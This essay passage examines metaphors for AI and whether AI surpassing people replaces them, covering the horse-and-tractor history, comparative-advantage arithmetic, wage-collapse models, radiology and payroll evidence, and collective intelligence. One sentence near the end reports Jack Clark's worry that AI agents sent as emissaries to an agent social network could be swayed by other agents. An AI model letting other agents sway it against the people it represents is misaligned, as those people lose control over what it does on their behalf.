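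The analogy fails at a different point, because it treats the energy people use as an input for making a product. A company that decides not to train a model saves the electricity, but people don't eat in order to become trained workers, and a society that needed to save energy wouldn't treat raising children as optional.

Pease and colleagues contrast the remark with Altman's earlier advice to think of AI systems as "tools" rather than "creatures". They argue that he chose the tool comparison to counter efforts at regulation and the later one to counter concerns about energy. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool and a child can both take a lot of energy to produce. But anyone who accepts that AI is only a tool has little reason to compare the electricity it uses with the food a child eats.

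### Should writers avoid such metaphors?

In a Windows on Theory post on metaphors for AI, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and too poorly understood for confident analogies. He is especially suspicious of articles for the general public that claim AI is nothing new, or will certainly have some effect, because it is "just like" something else. He uses metaphors in his own teaching, but suggests that people can usually say only that one aspect of AI is like something else.

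Barak's main example is the stochastic parrot. Developers do train language models to predict text, which is a kind of imitation. Barak compares two versions of GPT-3 and finds that the larger one was only a little better at predicting text but far better at subtracting three-digit numbers. It gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7 per cent, compared with 14 for the smaller one, and its subtraction accuracy was 94.2 per cent, compared with 9.2. This refutes the metaphor's implication that a slightly better imitator should be only slightly more useful. It leaves open whether the model understands what subtraction means, which was closer to Bender's original concern.

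Barak applies the same test to a metaphor he favours. He thinks training these models is more like human learning than like ordinary statistics. This implies that a model should learn much better if it sees easy examples before hard ones, as children do at school. In 2023 he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. The comparison could still be useful for other purposes, but someone who relied on it to design a training programme might have wasted a lot of time.

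Ethan Mollick deliberately calls AI an intern, but he also recognizes that analogies can mislead. In *Blinded by Analogies* (2023), he describes new users who thought of ChatGPT as a logical robot or a search engine. They asked it for facts, such as their own biographies, and gave up when it invented them. The comparison led them to use the chatbot for what it did worst and overlook what it did well, such as generating ideas. Mollick warned that even an accurate criticism of an analogy can go out of date. He predicted that AI would remain a terrible search engine for the foreseeable future, but chatbots that search the web and link to their sources are now common.

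Other researchers doubt that avoiding metaphors is possible. If Lakoff and Johnson are right that people understand most abstract things through concrete ones, people who drop one metaphor for intelligence will mostly replace it with another. Freire and colleagues point out that even "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. They call for descriptions that name a specific capacity and match the evidence for it. "The system summarises contracts, and lawyers found errors in one summary out of ten" meets this standard better than "the system understands law".

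Changing the words used to describe AI would also leave the chat window unchanged. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that this window is itself a metaphor, because people type messages to a language model as they do to a friend and watch dots blink while it "thinks". The paper calls for designs that make the differences from a person as noticeable as the similarities. One example is a music generator built into a boombox, which composes music to suit the user's dancing. People are likely to treat it as an object, although it also relies on a language model. This is a proposal, and the paper did not test whether such designs give users more accurate expectations.

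It is also unclear how much a warning would help. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later data, people who couldn't remember whether they had read "beast" or "virus" seemed just as influenced by the word as people who could. This suggests that noticing a metaphor may not be enough to cancel its effect, but it isn't direct evidence about warnings, because people can remember a word without knowing that it may mislead them.

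Barak and his critics mostly agree that a comparison is safe if somebody states what it implies and checks whether that is true. They disagree more about whether anyone will do this. A researcher can look up the subtraction scores of two versions of GPT-3, but a newspaper reader who is told that AI is a parrot or a genius usually can't check the comparison. The writer would have to check it first and print the result next to the metaphor.

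## If AI surpasses human intelligence, does it replace it?

Comparisons between AI and people often imply that a machine that performs better than a worker will take the worker's job. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reports that the major AI companies aim to build a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It also reports Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Readers could easily conflate the goal with the forecast.

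AI can surpass people at a task without replacing them in their jobs. An employer still has to decide whether a better machine is worth the money, including the cost of checking its output. If the machine makes the product cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the employer needs people as well. Some customers also want a person to do the work. Chess programs have been stronger than every grandmaster for about twenty years, but people still follow grandmaster tournaments.

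### Horses, engines and tractors

People who expect machines to replace workers often compare workers to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief did so in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Leontief argued that steam engines had made workers more valuable because somebody had to guide the machines. He expected computers to take over this guiding, making people less important in production, as horses became when farmers bought tractors.

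Leontief thought lower wages would only delay the replacement of workers by machines. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by giving the horses fewer oats, but horses can't live on much less than they already eat, and tractors keep improving. He also rejected the assurance that workers who lose one job will always find another, since nobody had found new work for the horses.

Horses had survived earlier inventions well. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart. But England did not end up with fewer horses, because cheaper transport led people to send more goods. Railways cut the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one in about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses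 working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Tractors and motor vehicles could eventually do almost everything that working horses did. The economist J. J. Csorba recorded the result for the United States Department of Agriculture in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959).

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Fall since 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | |
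| 1930 | 19.1 million | 26 per cent |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 44 per cent |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 70 per cent |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 87 per cent |

Engines were stronger than horses long before they replaced them. Early tractors were heavy and crude, and farmers mainly used them for demanding jobs such as ploughing. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), tractors became practical for more kinds of work after manufacturers introduced general-purpose models in the 1920s and rubber tyres in the 1930s. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor.

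Cost also mattered. Csorba cites a 1943 study in which farmers in the South spent up to 50 per cent less per acre on some operations when they used a tractor instead of mules. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. The tractor was better on these farms too, but they had too little work to pay for it, so mules lasted longest on small southern farms.

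Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, revived the analogy in his December 2025 essay "Horses". He argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but overtook horses suddenly, and that AI may overtake workers the same way. One of his examples is his own job. In 2024 he and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Within six months of Claude becoming good enough to answer some of them, Jones was receiving 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

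Jones writes that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Csorba's figures show a fall of about 60 per cent, so the change was slower than Jones suggests. But Jones's own job exposes a weakness in the reassuring story about canals, because growing demand protects workers only if machines can't meet it by themselves. Part of his job was answering questions, and when demand for answers grew more than sevenfold, Claude met all of the extra demand. Jones kept his job because it also included other work.

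So far Leontief's forecast has not come true for people. American unemployment topped 10 per cent in 1982, shortly before his chapter appeared, and has been far below that most of the time since. Median real wages have not fallen either. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone in 1900 could have said much the same about horses.

### What people have that horses lacked

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee accept that technology could make most human labour unnecessary, but they list several reasons why people would not share the fate of horses.

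People who own capital, such as shares in the companies that own the machines, could have an income without working. This would do little for people who own almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally held about 5 per cent of total wealth or less. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a share every year. Each eligible resident received $1,884 in 2014, so a dividend would have to be many times larger to replace a wage.

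Unlike horses, people can also vote. Leontief joked that if horses had been able to join the Republicans or the Democrats, Congress might have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. His serious proposal was to shorten working hours and supplement wages with public money. Voters could choose such policies or restrict the technology, which would protect incomes or slow the change but wouldn't make human labour more productive.

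Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if voting fails. But workers have often won concessions by refusing to work, and a strike is much less effective if machines can keep the factory running.

Unlike horses, people are also customers, and customers sometimes pay for human contact. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human jobs to last. Regulars go to a bar partly for the hospitality, and a good coach motivates people in a way that an exercise book can't. The few jobs left for horses exist for a similar reason, since people who want a pony ride need a pony, however good the alternatives are. Farmer Mac, which finances agricultural lending, reports that Americans still keep horses for both practical work and pleasure.

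The demand for human contact may be smaller than it looks. Bank customers once spoke to a cashier every time they withdrew money, and most switched to machines without missing the conversation. Some people may also accept a chatbot as company. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot was caring, most believed it. A therapist's future income depends partly on how many clients insist on a human and how much more they will pay for one.

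The horse population figures are a poor guide to what would happen to people. The number of horses followed the demand for their work because owners decided how many to breed and keep. Employers don't decide how many people there are, so the human equivalent of the horse's decline would be falling wages or employment, perhaps with no change in population.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

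Some economists reply to the horse analogy with the principle of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if they aren't good at the task.

Suppose a person and an AI system can both write reports and conduct visits, which are short video calls with patients.

| | Reports per hour | or visits per hour | Reports given up for each visit |
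|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the person gives up fewer reports for each visit. If the person spends an hour making visits instead of writing reports, they make ten more visits and write two fewer reports. The AI can then make ten fewer visits, which frees 12 minutes, enough for 20 reports. The total number of visits stays the same and the number of reports rises by 18, which seems to be a reason to employ the person.

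The person's pay depends on the price of AI. If anyone can rent unlimited AI hours for $1 each, and the AI handles 50 visits an hour, one visit sells for about $0.02. Patients who don't mind whether they talk to the AI or the person won't pay the person more than that, so the person earns about $0.20 for an hour of ten visits. That is more than the $0.02 they would earn from an hour of writing reports, but still too little to live on.

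The most that the person can earn in this market is

hourly wage = price of an AI hour × (10 ÷ 50)

The person could earn up to a fifth of the price of an AI hour, or $200 if that hour cost $1,000. Someone who needs $12.50 an hour to live on could earn that only if an AI hour cost at least $62.50. AI would make many goods cheaper, so a dollar might buy more. But farmers kept replacing horses even as the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

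*Learning (more) from horse employment history* has a similar example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or carry goods for 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or manage 50 ton-miles. Ploughing is the horse's comparative advantage. If a farmer has three acres to plough and uses the horse for one, the tractor can do another 10 ton-miles of transport. But if those ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

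The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform". Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) replaces workers with horses in their sentence, and replies that the last horses were not worth their feed and care.

### Will AI stay scarce?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, expects that AI may stay expensive enough to keep people in well-paid work. In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 worth of medical appointments or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 worth of value in the same appointments. But using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointments to the human. An Econlib article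 likewise argues that people will keep a role because human time and AI computing power are both limited.

Many technologists have told Smith that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. He answers that abundant AI would make society richer, and that richer people would find more valuable uses for it, so the price of using AI for a lesser task would stay high. This is possible, but demand alone doesn't keep a price up. If companies can build more computers whenever the price of computing exceeds the cost of building and running them, competition will push the price back towards that cost. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen for decades while people have used vastly more of it.

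Smith's argument therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. He thinks chip factories may provide one, since the cost of building them has doubled about every four years. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. He explains the decline of horses in the same way. Keeping horses took up city land and their owners' time, and once there were motor vehicles, owners had more profitable uses for both. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws to prevent data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

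Even if AI is scarce, a firm has no reason to employ a person who takes up more of the AI's time than they save. In the example above, the person's ten visits save the AI 12 minutes. If the AI needs more than 12 minutes to brief the person and correct their mistakes, the firm does better without them, whatever an AI hour costs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman's reply to Smith, objects more generally that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in conditions far from those economists developed it for. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* emphasises that the principle doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

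Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the case for a collapse. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b determine how much labour and capital contribute. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

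wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

If AI can do everything a worker can, every new AI system adds to the supply of labour, L. Suppose the exponents on labour and capital, a and b, are 2/3 and 1/3. If labour grew eightfold and capital stayed the same, the wage would halve, since 8^(−1/3) = 1/2. If capital also grew eightfold, the wage would not change.

Barnett adds land, which nobody can produce more of. If the exponents for labour, capital and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would again halve the wage. Better technology could make up for this by doubling A, so wages might rise for many years, but Barnett expects them to fall eventually because technology can't improve for ever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

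In the past, wages couldn't stay below what a worker needs to survive, because some workers would starve and the rest would become more valuable. An AI system needs only electricity and hardware, so its minimum cost could be lower than a person's. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Neither probability comes from the formula, and the argument about the limits of technology can't support the 20-year estimate, since those limits may be thousands of years away. A wage collapse by 2045 would require AI workers to multiply much faster than the factories, roads and ideas that make labour productive.

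Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make most people much better off even as their wages collapsed, because people also receive income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the public accepting this view. Their conclusion relies on people, unlike horses, being able to own investments. Piketty's figures make this the least secure difference between people and horses, since most people would need a much larger share of the investments than they have now.

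### What has happened to jobs?

Radiology is a well-known test of the claim that better machines replace people. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. She cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues.

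If AI took over all the image reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64 per cent as many radiologists. A 56 per cent increase in scans would restore the original number (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). Radiology is an imperfect test of whether AI that surpasses people replaces them, because many of the programs did worse in ordinary hospitals than in trials. Jobs grew partly because the programs had not yet surpassed the radiologists.

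Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, from millions of American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm.

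Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. They combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours. Two years after chatbots arrived, average earnings and hours had hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 2 per cent.

The results are compatible because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, which would barely change an average over workers of all ages. Most farmers treated horses similarly at first. According to Csorba, only 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to slaughter in inspected plants, and many of the rest probably died of old age and weren't replaced. The payroll and Danish studies predate the agents of late 2025, which could complete some tasks that take a skilled person several hours, so they can't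 settle how such agents will affect employment.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* models the years up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, economic output is 32 per cent higher by then, and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, though it may still be higher than today's. Other occupations gain both workers and pay. These projections come from a company that sells AI. Even this scenario looks quite unlike what happened to working horses when machines replaced them, because people move to other jobs. Whether they could keep doing so would depend on how soon robots could do those jobs too.

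### Aeroplanes, pigeons and submarines

The comparison with flight separates the question of whether machines will surpass people from whether they will resemble them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that engineers succeeded at artificial flight after they stopped imitating birds and started studying aerodynamics. The goal of aeronautics, they add, is not to build machines that fly "so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons". They use the comparison to argue that AI researchers should study the principles of intelligence instead of trying to make machines pass for human.

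The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in a 1984 talk that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, although neither moves the way animals do. Russian speakers use the same verb for both fish and submarines. The choice of verb doesn't affect how deep a submarine can dive. Likewise, an employer can replace a translator with a program without deciding whether the program thinks.

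The blog post *This engine has no horses* (lmorchard, 2025) compares "thinking" in AI to "horsepower" in cars. An engine contains no horses but still gets people where they want to go. The comparison also shows how a unit can make a claim to surpass nature exact, though intelligence has no equivalent unit. To sell steam engines to people who used horses, James Watt defined one horsepower as 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute. A 200-horsepower engine has about 200 times a horse's steady pulling power, but horsepower doesn't measure the ability to jump fences or find the way home.

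Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird, yet they did not replace birds. This is usually taken to mean that AI can exceed human intelligence without replacing people. But most birds never had a job that an aeroplane could take. Some pigeons did have jobs. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter, who later founded the Reuters news agency, used them to carry share prices between Brussels and Aachen because no telegraph line connected the two cities. Once a line did, he no longer needed his pigeons, while wild pigeons were unaffected.

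People resemble both the carrier pigeons that Reuter replaced with the telegraph and wild pigeons, which fly for their own purposes. People do jobs for others, and a better or cheaper machine can end those jobs, as the electric lamp ended the lamplighter's. They also think for their own purposes, such as bringing up children or understanding a poem, and have no reason to stop because a machine does these things better. But most adults need the income from their jobs to support this part of their lives.

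The analogy with birds is also too reassuring about side effects. Aeroplanes don't compete with birds for work, but airports drain marshes and scare birds off runways. Smith's worry about data centres is similar. A technology can harm people by using land or energy they need, whether or not it takes their jobs.

### Is human intelligence collective?

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and biologist Jennifer Rodger (2026) call comparing AI with an individual person a category error. They argue that human intelligence is collective, since no scientist works alone and even language developed over thousands of years of social interaction. They also argue that it is embodied, because infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention before they reason abstractly. AI systems, in their view, process information in isolation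 and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning.

They add that models trained on online text absorb the assumptions of a small part of the world's population. About 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. Training models on text from other models could amplify the errors.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the comparison for a related reason. They class AI as a cultural technology, like markets and libraries. A market price condenses information from many buyers and sellers, and a language model does something similar with text. If this view is right, asking whether AI is more intelligent than a person is like asking whether the price system is more intelligent than a shopkeeper.

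Both arguments count against the claim that one model surpasses humanity because it beats individual people at exams. They count much less against the claim that AI will replace workers, because employers hire individuals. An accountant relies on centuries of other people's work, including double-entry bookkeeping, but so does a program trained on accounting textbooks. A firm compares what each would add to the organisation it already has. Cultural technologies have ended jobs before. Printing made most scribes unnecessary, although it also created work for printers and booksellers.

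A cultural technology also needs people to keep contributing new knowledge, and AI may discourage them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25 per cent compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Programmers were presumably getting their answers from the chatbot, which had learned partly from answers that earlier programmers had posted publicly. AI can therefore replace some, but not all, of the human cooperation it depends on.

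Developers now build systems in which several AI agents divide up a task, exchange results and criticise each other's work, so the claim that AI systems work in isolation is out of date. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents led by one of them did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its own test of research questions. The groups used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than cooperating.

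Groups of AI agents don't always do better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group. On a financial task whose parts the agents could work on separately, the best kind of group did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Human committees have similar trouble with work that one person could do step by step.

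Agents have also begun to talk to each other outside such teams. In his newsletter *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He expects people to send agents into such places as emissaries and worries that other agents will sway those emissaries. Moltbook is weak evidence that AI can build a culture of its own, because people can tell their agents what to post. But it shows that AI systems are not limited to answering one person at a time.

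Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make a stronger argument about diversity. Groups of people can outperform their best members partly because the members know different things, whereas copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing models from different companies or giving agents different information, although many models learn from much the same text. People who have worked in a hospital or village still know things that nobody has written down. A group of agents could use that knowledge only if somebody told them, or if they had bodies or instruments to find it out themselves.
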